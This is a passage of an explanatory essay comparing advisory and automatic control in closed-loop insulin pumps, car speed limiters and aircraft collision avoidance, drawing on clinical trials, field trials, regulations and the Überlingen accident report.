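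The pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. When DBLG2 predicts low glucose that stopping basal insulin will not prevent, it calculates an amount of carbohydrate and prompts the wearer to eat it. An automatic product therefore becomes advisory when the danger is greatest, because it cannot deliver carbohydrate itself. Some developers want to close this gap by adding a second hormone, glucagon, which raises glucose.

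There are two main families of algorithm for the third step. Proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, comes from industrial engineering and works from the error e, which is current glucose minus target:

Insulin rate = basal + K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The first term after the basal rate responds to how high glucose is now. The second responds to how long it has been high, so a small error that persists eventually increases the dose. The third responds to how fast glucose is rising or falling, so a reading of 12 leads to more insulin when glucose is rising than when it is falling. Engineers choose the three constants and usually add a correction for insulin still active, because the plain formula doesn't account for it.

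Model predictive control, or MPC, contains a mathematical model of how a person's glucose responds to insulin and food. The software tries out many possible sequences of future doses on the model and picks the one with the lowest cost, which in a simple version is:

Cost = sum of (predicted glucose − target)² + λ × sum of (change in dose)²

It then delivers only the first dose in the sequence and recalculates everything after the next reading. The constant λ discourages jumps. A designer can also penalize a predicted low more heavily than an equally large high, so this formula contains part of the product's goal, and few wearers will ever see it.

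*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) describes PID as reactive and MPC as predictive. This is a fair summary but slightly too simple, because the rate-of-change term in PID is already a crude forecast. The MiniMed 780G pump uses PID. Tandem's Control-IQ and Cambridge's CamAPS use MPC, and DBLG2 uses its own form of MPC.

### Dosing for a meal that nobody announced

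Suppose the same woman starts lunch at 6 mmol/L, eats 60 g of carbohydrate and enters nothing into the pump. This example uses a very simple loop and invented readings. Every 15 minutes, the software predicts her glucose half an hour ahead by assuming the latest rise will continue at the same rate. It divides the predicted excess over 6 by 2 to get the insulin needed, subtracts what it has already given, and delivers at most 1 unit on top of the basal supply. For simplicity, all the insulin counts as active throughout.

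| Minutes after first bite | Glucose | Forecast | Units needed | Units already given | Dose now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0 |

After an hour the loop has given 3.6 units without any estimate of the meal. At 90 minutes her glucose is twice the target, but the loop gives nothing because the insulin already in her body should correct the forecast excess. If her glucose stays high as that insulin wears off, the loop will resume dosing. Without the cap and the subtraction for insulin already in her body, the loop would have given 16.7 units on the same readings, for a meal that needs 6.

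The weakness is that the insulin arrives late. If she had announced the meal, she would have received all 6 units before eating. Patients who built their own systems reduced this delay with frequent small doses, which they call supermicroboluses. The software balances these doses by cutting the basal supply.

Thabit, Lim and colleagues measured the effect of an unannounced 60 g meal in *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025). Eighteen adults with type 1 diabetes each spent two days in a research unit, using the hybrid CamAPS FX loop, and ate the same lunch without a meal dose. With standard insulin, they spent 19% of the next four hours (about 45 minutes) in the target glucose range. With a faster-acting insulin, the figure was 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. The loop was safe in that nobody had low blood glucose that needed treatment,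 but it was a poor replacement for a dose before lunch.

Smaller meals cause less trouble. Lo Presti and colleagues gave 20 adolescents breakfasts with about 30 g of carbohydrate, some announced and some not. Over the next four hours, their glucose was in range 83% of the time after announced breakfasts and 67% after unannounced ones. In both cases, it was back near its starting point by the end of the four hours. A person's dose can be too large as well as too late, and the adolescents spent more time below range after announced breakfasts (2.5% against 0.4%).

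In the same study, the PID pump handled unannounced breakfasts better than the MPC pump, with an average glucose rise after two hours of 3.1 mmol/L against 4.8. This does not settle which type of algorithm is better, because only ten adolescents used each pump, they were already using it before the study, and the two pumps worked with different sensors. The difference may be due as much to how each manufacturer tuned its product as to the mathematics.

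### Trials of the pump against the patient

Insulin research directly compares advice with automatic action, which the laboratory experiments mostly do not. The wearer of a sensor-augmented pump sees her glucose readings and sets the doses herself, while in a closed loop, software controls the same sort of sensor and pump.

A pivotal trial of Control-IQ in type 1 diabetes used this comparison. UVA Health's *FDA Approves UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas* reports that researchers assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to use either the hybrid loop or a sensor-augmented pump for six months. Time in range rose significantly in the loop group but did not change in the other group. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the loop developed ketoacidosis because of a fault in the equipment that carries insulin from the pump to the body. UVA Health is an interested party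 because the University of Virginia developed the algorithm, but the trial itself was published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

A later version, Control-IQ+, has been tested in people with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and some patients eventually need to take it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes a 13-week trial with 319 people. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the loop, and from 51% to 52% in a group that kept its usual injections or pump and also used a glucose sensor. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours 20 minutes a day. People using the loop gained more weight (2.4 kg against 0.9 kg), and one of them had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

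Many people in the comparison group were injecting, so that trial tested the pump and the software together. A much smaller French trial isolated the effect of the software. Seventeen people with type 2 diabetes wore a pump and a sensor throughout. Diabeloop's earlier algorithm, DBLG1, controlled the pump for six weeks, and the patients controlled it for another six. Their glucose was in range 76% of the time with the algorithm and 61% when they controlled the pump themselves.

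*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 people in all. Closed loops added 22 percentage points of time in range, or more than five hours a day. This figure probably overstates what automating the dose achieves for somebody living at home. Half of the trials took place in hospital, and the trials did not all use the same range. In at least two, patients on conventional treatment wore sensors whose readings they could not see. When the researchers left out the French and Control-IQ+ trials, which both gave the comparison group readable sensors, the pooled benefit rose to 25 points. Part of the 22 points may therefore come from the sensor readings rather than from automatic dosing. The 14 or 15 points in the French and Control-IQ+ trials seem a better guide.

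The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that loops do not increase serious adverse events. Adverse events of all kinds were 61% more common with the loops. The estimate for serious events was also 61% higher, but the uncertainty range ran from 17% lower to more than triple the rate. The eight trials recorded few severe lows, so they cannot rule out a moderate increase. Some of the paper's reporting is also careless. For example, it gives the difference in total daily insulin as 4.8 units in the abstract and 2.08 in the results.

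Together, the trials provide good evidence for automating basal insulin and corrections. But in the earlier experiments' terms, they measure routine performance, and they provide little evidence about how well people cope when automated delivery stops.

### What a day without announcements costs

Poor results after a single large meal show up less in a daily average, because much of the day is not mealtime. In Diabeloop's (2026) comparison of European DBLG1 users, those who declared less than one meal a day were in range 67% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who declared three or more, a difference of about 80 minutes a day.

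This figure comes from a company, and users chose how many meals to announce. People who announce few meals may also be less careful about their diabetes generally, which would exaggerate the effect of not announcing, or they may eat less carbohydrate, which would hide it. But randomised trials suggest an effect of similar size. In a Diabeloop trial with 49 adolescents, time in range was 5.9 percentage points lower without announcements. The CLOSE-IT trial, whose preliminary results Lal and colleagues report, tested a patient-built system in adults for 12 weeks after a practice period. Final time in range was 66% for those who stopped announcing meals and 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, with an uncertainty range from a 6.2-point loss to a 1.7-point gain.

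Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the goal. A clinic may want the highest possible time in range. The patient may want that too, but may also want to eat lunch without counting carbohydrate, and after twenty years of counting, a few percentage points of time in range could seem a small loss. Some people also do much worse than the average, as Diabeloop acknowledges.

### What regulators cleared, and for whom

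On 21 January 2026 Diabeloop announced DBLG2 as the first product cleared in both the United States and Europe for which "meal announcements are no longer mandatory". In March it reissued the announcement "to more precisely reflect the FDA-cleared Intended Use". In the new version, the company told patients to announce their meals and presented the automatic corrections as help with unexpected glucose rises. It also clarified that the figures on skipped meals came from DBLG1 in Europe. Over those six weeks the company changed its description of what patients should rely on the software to do, without changing the software.

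The FDA cleared DBLG2 on 19 December 2025 as a hybrid closed loop for people aged 12 or over with type 1 diabetes. It is an interoperable automated glycemic controller, meaning dosing software that can work with separately cleared pumps and sensors from other companies. These controllers are Class II devices, the FDA's middle risk class. Their makers can use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

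Diabeloop chose Tidepool Loop as the product for comparison. The clinical evidence for Tidepool Loop came from an observational study of 1,250 people using DIY Loop, software that people with diabetes and their families had built for themselves. Members of their movement, which used the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, had connected ordinary pumps and sensors to home-made controllers years before any company sold a closed loop. Diabeloop also submitted its own evidence from six trials, but its product was cleared partly because it resembled software that began as a patients' project.

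Patient-built systems also let users eat without announcing meals before commercial systems did. Lal and colleagues note that OpenAPS, the best-known patient-built algorithm, has more adjustable settings than any other insulin system, and anybody can read its code. Once set up, it can need less daily attention than most commercial products. This fits Shneiderman's argument that more automation need not mean less human control, although users exercise that control mostly during set-up. However, most patient-built systems have no regulatory clearance or dedicated support line, and few clinicians know how to adjust them. The review is sympathetic to the movement, and one of its writers, Dana Lewis, lists OpenAPS as her affiliation.

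Europe went further than the FDA in January 2026. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced that a notified body, one of the organisations that assess medical devices for the European market, had approved a version of CamAPS for type 1 diabetes that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor doses before meals. The Cambridge company sells the feature as CamAPS Liberty. According to CamDiab and mylife Diabetes Care's *CamDiab und mylife Diabetes Care läuten eine neue Ära im Diabetesmanagement ein*, nearly 1,200 people had used it before it went on sale in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September 2026.

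Published evidence for Liberty is still limited. diabetes-news' *Spannende Kongress-Neuigkeiten zu AID-Systemen* (2026) reports a study of 26 adults and 12 adolescents whose time in range improved by 13% over eight weeks. The participants had only moderate control beforehand, so the improvement does not show how Liberty compares with a hybrid loop used by someone who announces every meal.

One product is thus intended to work even when the wearer skips a meal announcement, while the other's instructions call for one, though both would respond with extra insulin. Other companies are moving in the same direction. The MiniMed Fit, a pump the FDA cleared in November 2026, can give more insulin when it detects a meal that the wearer forgot or underestimated, but MiniMed still describes its fully closed loop as investigational.

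Regulators are still approving new advisory products. In March 2026, MiniMed (2026) announced European approval of MiniMed Go, for people who inject insulin several times a day. According to Fierce Biotech's *Newly minted MiniMed nets EU approval for 780G pump and Abbott's Instinct*, it connects a glucose sensor with an insulin pen, which in the American version is a smart pen called the InPen. The patient still has to inject the insulin, so MiniMed Go can only advise. Updates can change more in a pump, which delivers the insulin itself. When the FDA cleared DBLG2, it also accepted a plan for future changes, and Diabeloop can make any change that fits the plan without applying for a new clearance.

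### What the wearer can stop, and how quickly

The wearer of a hybrid loop has plenty of formal control. With DBLG2, she can switch off automatic dosing, change the basal rate or give herself extra insulin. She can also change the glucose target, but only within 100 to 130 mg/dL. Wearers can turn CamAPS Liberty on and off, so they can use it for a stressful week and then go back to announcing meals. According to Diabetes-Kids' *CamAPS Liberty*, they can still give insulin manually and use two modes called Boost and Ease-off.

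Stopping the pump, however, has no effect on the rapid-acting insulin already delivered, which works for up to about six hours. The only quick remedy for too much is sugar. An override is therefore most useful before a dose, but nobody can review 288 decisions a day, many of them made during sleep. In practice the wearer supervises by responding to alarms. DBLG2 sounds one if glucose falls below 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L), and its instructions exclude anybody who could not notice alarms because of severe uncorrected hearing or sight problems, as well as people who are unwilling to follow the instructions or unable to stay in touch with a clinician. Every user must complete training with a certified trainer. Diabeloop can therefore choose and prepare the people who supervise its product to some extent, unlike the boiler's manufacturer.

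If the phone loses contact with the sensor or the pump, DBLG2 falls back on a basal pattern programmed in advance. This sensibly keeps some insulin flowing, but the system no longer reduces the dose before a low or corrects a high. The bolus calculator also stops filling in its recommendation from the sensor reading, leaving the wearer to do more of the work with less information.

A sensor that sends a believable but wrong reading is harder to deal with than one that goes silent. Suppose the simple loop described earlier receives a steady reading of 12 when the woman's glucose is 6. It calculates a need for 3 units and, because of the 1-unit cap, gives them in three doses over half an hour, which is still enough to cause a severe low. A dose calculator would recommend the same 3 units at once, but she might notice that she feels fine, has not eaten and has no reason to be at 12. She might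 also accept the recommendation without checking, as many of the students in the capsule experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis with the contrary readings in front of them.

The delivery equipment can also fail. During the study by Thabit and colleagues, one participant's infusion set became blocked, and glucose and ketones (the acids behind ketoacidosis) rose even though the algorithm was working. The participant needed a manual correction and a new set, and recovered within two hours. Staff were on hand in the research unit, but at home the wearer has to work out that insulin the app records as delivered has not reached her.

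Handling these failures requires the skills that automation makes less necessary. A hybrid loop preserves some of them because its wearer still estimates carbohydrate every day, but she gets little practice at adjusting basal insulin or corrections. With a system that doesn't need meal announcements, she may lose practice at all of these skills. The capsule experiment lasted hours and most of the insulin trials lasted weeks or months, so neither can show how well someone would calculate a dose after five years of relying on a pump. A clinic could easily test this by asking experienced users to do the 60 g calculation without their phones.

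How people use the most automated systems already hints at the problem. Lal and colleagues observe that when the system handles meals, users find it harder to remember to announce things the software still cannot anticipate, such as exercise, because they make announcements less often. Exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin, so a user who forgets to announce a run may have too much insulin left from lunch while running.

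## Speed limiters in cars, from a warning to a limit the driver cannot exceed

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a car's speed with the local speed limit and helps or forces the driver to keep to it. A speeding driver endangers himself and other people who haven't agreed to the risk, whereas someone who overrides an insulin pump badly mostly endangers herself.

The versions of ISA differ less in their parts than in who decides how fast the car goes. SWOV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2015), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute, divides them into four:

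| Version | What happens at the limit | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The car displays the limit | Drive at any speed |
| Warning | The car flashes or beeps | Ignore it |
| Intervening | The accelerator pushes back | Press harder |
| Automatic control | The car disregards the accelerator | Nothing |

Informing and warning are decision support. A pedal that pushes back is arguably decision support too, because the driver still sets the speed. Automatic control is decision automation. Another design, not in the table, cuts engine power at the limit but lets the driver cancel the cut, so it is automation with an override.

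### How the car finds the limit

Most systems read speed limit signs with a camera near the rear-view mirror and use satellite positioning to locate the car on a digital map that stores a limit for each road. The car compares the two limits before it displays one, according to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?*

The camera and the map can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The camera can read a temporary sign at roadworks that no map contains, but it can miss a sign behind a lorry or pick up one meant for a slip road. The map works in fog and on roads without signs, but it goes out of date. SWOV cites an estimate from a 2012 study that the Dutch maps then available had the right limit for 70 to 90% of road length.

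Even a correct limit may be the wrong speed for the conditions. In a Finnish simulator experiment that SWOV lists, ISA advised drivers on icy roads to stay below the usual limit. Their average speed went up, possibly because the advised speed was still higher than the one they would have chosen.

### The British field trials

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports four trials funded by the UK Department for Transport in and around Leeds and Leicestershire. Private motorists and people who drove for work each had a Skoda Fabia fitted with a speed limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first 28 days, on for the next 112 and off again for the last 28, so each person's driving could be compared with and without it. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km.

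The limiter worked in steps:

1. A computer in the boot located the car on a digital map and looked up the limit.
2. Well below the limit, the accelerator worked normally.
3. Within 10% of the limit, the computer calculated how much throttle would hold the car at the limit, compared this with what the driver was asking for, and sent the smaller amount to the engine.
4. If the driver asked for over 40% more than that, the pedal vibrated.
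5. If the car still went more than 2% over the limit, the computer applied the brakes.

The driver could turn off the limiter with a red button on the steering wheel or by pushing the accelerator to the floor. It came back on when the driver pressed a green button or when the car's speed next fell below the limit.

| Speed limit | Distance over the limit, before | With the limiter on | After | Distance driven with the limiter overridden |
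|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The drop from 39.5% to 35.0% on 30 mph roads looks small for a car meant to stop its driver from speeding. Overrides explain only part of the remaining speeding, since drivers overrode the limiter for about 8% of the distance on those roads. The engineers had also set the throttle cut-off loosely so that the cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them drift slightly above it on flat or downhill roads. Drivers who had watched the speedometer now tended to rely on the feel of the pedal.

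The limiter mainly reduced the highest speeds. The 85th percentile speed, which the cars exceeded for 15% of the distance, fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads. Average speeds fell less, by 0.7 and 3.1 mph, because the limiter had little effect on driving that was already within the limit. It made no significant difference on 60 mph roads, which are mostly country roads where bends and traffic already keep speeds down.

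Once the researchers turned the limiter off, speeding went back to about its old level, and the cars' records from the four trials combined show no lasting reduction. These records are better evidence of speeding than the questionnaires, which suggested a more lasting change. Drivers reported a weaker intention to speed at the end of the trial than at the start, and fewer driving errors and violations even after the limiter was off. They had also become less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good.

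Drivers overrode the limiter more if they were young, were male, or had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most needed the limiter tended to use it least. Drivers also overrode it more often as they covered more distance, and the increase did not level off at any consistent point. Four months may therefore have been too short to show how people would treat a limiter they had owned for years. The sample was probably also better behaved than the public, because the researchers had turned away volunteers with drink-driving convictions or more than two accidents in the previous three years.

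### Estimating the accidents prevented

A trial of twenty cars is too small to show whether ISA prevents accidents, because accidents are rare. Researchers instead measure how ISA changes speed and use a model to estimate the resulting change in risk. One well-known model raises the ratio of new speed to old speed to the power of 2 for injury accidents, 3 for serious ones and 4 for fatal ones.

In the British trials, the limiter cut average speed on 70 mph roads from 67.1 to 64.1 mph, a ratio of about 0.954. The model gives:

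- Injury accidents: 0.954² ≈ 0.91, or 9% fewer
- Fatal accidents: 0.954⁴ ≈ 0.83, or 17% fewer

This calculation does not account for an important effect of the limiter, which slowed the fastest driving much more than the average. Carsten's *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* estimates the reductions for Great Britain using existing models fitted to real crash data. The table compares his estimates with those he and Tate published in 2005, as SWOV reports them.

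| Version | Carsten's estimate for Great Britain | Carsten and Tate, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 2.7% fewer injury accidents | 10–13% |
| Limiter with an override | 12.0% | 10–18% |
| Limiter without an override | 28.9% | 20–36% |

The lower 2005 figures are for fixed speed limits, and the higher ones are for limits that change with weather and traffic. Both assume that every car has ISA and that it doesn't change how people drive in other ways, so SWOV calls them a best case.

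The two sets of figures are fairly similar for limiters but differ for advice. In the 2005 figures, advice on fixed limits appeared to prevent as many injury accidents as a limiter that the driver could switch off, but in the later figures it prevents less than a quarter as many. The 2.7% figure is only a rough estimate, but in both sets a limiter without an override has by far the largest benefit.

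Carsten later estimated that the override removes more than half of the possible benefit, although drivers in the trials used it for only a small part of the distance. This is plausible, because people override a limiter when they want to go fast, and risk rises steeply with speed. However, the British trials did not include a limiter without an override, so the 28.9% figure depends on the assumption that drivers would not make up for lost speed in other ways. SWOV cites experiments in which drivers with ISA accepted smaller gaps when merging, followed more closely or braked later. The British trials provide some evidence to the contrary, since hard braking was less frequent per kilometre with the limiter on.

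Carsten helped run the trials and used these slides to argue for legislation. He predicted that leaving ISA to the market would prevent 13% of Britain's fatal crashes between 2010 and 2070, and that regulation would prevent 30%. He wanted the European Union to require a limiter with an override.

### What the European Union requires

The EU made ISA compulsory but did not insist on a limiter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires ISA on new motor vehicles, and it has applied to newly approved models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Every car must display the limit when the driver exceeds it, and the manufacturer then chooses one of these responses:

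- **A flashing sign, then a sound.** The sound starts after six seconds if the car is just over the limit and after three if it is 30% over. It must stop within five seconds.
- **A flashing sign, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back.** The delays are the same, but the pedal may continue for up to 12 seconds.
- **A pedal that pushes back, with no other warning.** It must start within 1.5 seconds and stop within 20.
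- **Speed control.** The car tries to hold its speed at or below the limit.

The warnings are time-limited to reduce annoyance. After five seconds of beeping, the sign flashes for a few seconds more. A driver who puts up with the beeping can then keep speeding in silence until something, such as a lower speed limit, triggers a new warning.

Drivers can switch ISA off, but it comes back on when they next start the car. According to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the road safety campaign group ETSC, every permitted type must also have an override. Where the car cuts engine power, the driver overrides it by pushing the accelerator further down. A version that drivers could not switch off would therefore need a change in the law, and press claims that the EU plans one deserve little weight unless they cite a Commission document.

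The Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit. Its practical reasons include missing or vandalised signs, bad weather and complicated local rules. The system also does not have to account for every condition that changes a limit, such as towing a trailer or the time of day.

The Car Expert reports that in most cars ISA warns the driver but does not limit the speed. If Carsten's figures are roughly right, manufacturers have mostly chosen the type with the smallest benefit. However, his advisory version differed from today's warnings, and a beep that is turned back on every time the car starts may have a larger benefit than a warning drivers had to turn on themselves.

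### Misread limits and drivers who switch off

To win approval, a car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. In June 2026 Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, called for a different measure. Its engineers drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and also counted how often each showed the right limit after the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

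| Car | Correct by distance | Correct after a change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

An invented journey shows how the two scores can differ so much. A car travels 36 miles on motorways and 4 miles in town, and the speed limit changes eight times. The car misses two of the changes in town and shows the wrong limit for 0.3 miles each time. It shows the right limit for 39.4 of the 40 miles (98.5%) and for 3.4 of the 4 miles in town (85%), so it would meet both requirements. But it misses a quarter of the changes, probably where the driver most needs to know the limit.

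The Auto Express headline that cars fail to read signs "25% of the time" is easy to misunderstand. The MG got about a quarter of the limit changes wrong, but it showed the wrong limit for only about 9% of the distance. The study covers just three models on British roads, and the published scores do not separate limits that were too high from limits that were too low. A limit that is too low produces a pointless beep in a warning system, but it could make a limiter slow the car in fast traffic.

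FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* reports that cars in the tests displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which legally exists on UK roads. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out such readings, partly because some cars feed them to adaptive cruise control, which could then brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that cars should probably have to recognise at least 90% of speed limit changes. Of the three cars tested, only the BMW would pass. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, is also planning road tests over about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries.

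Al-Ani said that errors like these are why people switch ISA off. They probably do contribute, but he gave no figures for how many people switch it off. Manufacturers expect drivers to do so and provide shortcuts, which Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* describes. In a Ford, Kia or BMW, the driver holds down a button on the steering wheel, and a Mercedes has an icon on the screen. A driver who uses the shortcut at the start of every trip is in effect driving without ISA.

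Better evidence should exist, because the 2021 regulation required manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA on and off, and how often drivers override the limit. National authorities were to send combined figures to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. Figures broken down by type of feedback could show whether drivers tolerate a stiff pedal better than a beep, which a road test of three cars cannot show.

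More accurate readings would not remove every objection. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from an insurer-funded American research body, cites a survey in which about half of drivers said they would accept a system that actively slowed the car. According to SWOV's summary of the research, drivers are less willing to accept ISA the more it controls them, although the most controlling systems also do the most good.

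### Limiters for convicted speeders

American states have taken a narrower approach, restraining drivers who have already broken the law. A Virginia law passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026 lets a court order a limiter for a driver convicted of exceeding 100 mph, instead of suspending the driver's licence. Other states, including Maryland and Illinois, adopted laws for convicted speeders in 2025 and 2026.

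This reaches the people whom a voluntary system tends to miss. A limiter restricts an ordinary driver, but a convicted driver who would otherwise lose his licence gains some freedom, because he can still drive to work. SWOV similarly says that serious offenders may accept a limiter much more readily if they would otherwise lose their licences.

The closest evidence in SWOV's review is a Dutch trial with serious traffic offenders. For three months, some drove with a limiter and others with a warning that turned into a limiter if they kept speeding. Both designs greatly reduced speeding violations, and the drivers said they tailgated less. But other road users tailgated and overtook them more, and the offenders paid much less attention to speed limits. If the British result applies to offenders, they will go back to speeding when a court order ends, and they may also have lost the habit of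 looking for signs.

A limiter also controls only the car it is fitted to, so an offender can avoid it by borrowing another. It doesn't prevent people from driving drunk, or from driving at 60 mph in heavy rain because that is the posted limit.

### Who should hold the override

Drivers often defend the override as a way to accelerate out of danger. Overtaking is the most convincing case. Suppose a driver is passing a lorry that is doing 50 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit, and has to gain 50 metres on it. At a steady 60 mph, this takes about 11 seconds and 300 metres. At 70 mph, it takes less than 6 seconds and about 175 metres. If an oncoming car appears halfway through, the extra speed could save lives. Drivers in the British trials felt at greater risk with the limiter when they overtook or drove in fast traffic.

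A driver who knows that his car will not exceed 60 can decide not to overtake a lorry, and one who has already pulled out can often brake and drop back behind it. Lai and colleagues cite studies of traffic conflicts in which drivers avoided trouble by braking in 63 to 98% of cases. Emergencies that a driver can escape only by speeding are probably rare. They are still a reason to allow some kind of override, but a weak reason to let it last as long as the driver likes.

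Wrong limits are a better reason to allow an override. If the three cars in Thatcham's tests had enforced every limit they displayed, the best would have enforced a wrong one after about one in ten speed limit changes, and the worst after about one in four. Some of those limits would have been too high, which is no more harmful than having no limiter. But a car that slows to 30 mph on a motorway because its camera has read the wrong sign endangers the people behind it, so an override can protect other road users as well as endanger them.

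Drivers' freedom is harder to weigh. *Enjoy driving with ISA*, by the road safety charity Brake, answers the complaint about the nanny state by pointing out that drivers can always turn ISA off or override it. This is a fair defence of the system the EU requires, but not of a limiter without an override. Anyone who wants such a limiter has to argue that drivers have no right to turn it off or override it.

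That argument has some force. A limit that drivers cannot exceed mostly takes away their freedom to speed, and pedestrians bear much of the risk of speeding without getting any of the benefit. The FAA requires manual override in automated systems because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. That reason is weaker here, because holding a driver responsible after a fatal crash does not help the person who was killed. In the British trials, drivers overrode the limiter for 13% of the distance they drove on 20 mph roads, where pedestrians are most likely to be about. However, only half of the participants drove on such roads, and most did not go far on them.

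However, people can normally break a law and explain themselves afterwards. A man driving his injured daughter to hospital may have a good excuse for doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, but a limiter cannot take it into account. A universal limiter would also restrict millions of careful drivers to control a minority. Even so, after driving with a limiter for months, 56% of the British participants approved of making everyone use one, and 62% approved of requiring them in new cars, while 54% would have had one in their own car if its use was voluntary. Some evidently wanted limiters for other people more than for themselves, which makes sense if much of the benefit comes from other drivers slowing down.

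A drawback of putting the override on the accelerator is that pressing harder works equally well whether the driver is correcting a mistake, escaping a collision or just late. A designer could limit each override to twenty seconds, or allow only a few a month. The limiter could also enforce a limit only when the camera and the map agree, and otherwise just warn the driver. For most drivers, letting them override the limiter by pressing harder seems the right choice until cars read limits more reliably. Allowing only a few short overrides, each recorded for the court, is easier to justify for somebody convicted of driving at over 100 mph. Ordinary European cars could not keep such a record under the present rules, because the Commission barred ISA systems from storing or transmitting data about individual cases of speeding unless the system needs the data to work or other EU vehicle rules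 require it.

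## Aircraft collision avoidance, by instruction to the pilot and by automatic recovery

Most drivers have time to decide whether to override a speed limiter, but pilots on a collision course often have less than half a minute to act. Aviation engineers have tried both advising the pilot and automating the response. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry, tells pilots to climb or descend and leaves the flying to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot.

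### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers. It relies on transponders, radio units that answer a query with the aircraft's identity and altitude, so it cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. It goes through these steps:

1. About once a second, TCAS sends out a query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply.
2. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply itself gives its altitude.
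3. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.
4. When that time falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also close vertically, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and prepare to act.
5. At between 15 and 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "descend, descend", and an instrument shows the required vertical speed.
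6. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Two airliners flying towards each other can close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so 25 seconds before they meet they are still 6.25 nautical miles (11.6 km) apart. If they were closing at 300 knots, they would be only about 2 nautical miles apart with the same time left. A warning based on distance alone would come too late for fast encounters or too early for slow ones.

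Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, set out the response that the international standard expects. The pilot starts to act within five seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. Suppose an aircraft in level flight has 25 seconds left and its pilot must climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second:

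- In the first 5 seconds, it gains nothing.
- In the next 3.1 seconds, it builds up to the required rate and gains about 39 feet.
- In the remaining 16.9 seconds, it gains about 422 feet.

The aircraft climbs about 460 feet in total, which gives 920 feet of separation if the other aircraft descends in the same way. Each further second of delay reduces the altitude change by 25 feet per aircraft. If the other aircraft also climbs at that rate, they gain no separation.

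### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled by the same centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened from the aircraft's recorders.

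| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to climb |
| 34 | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
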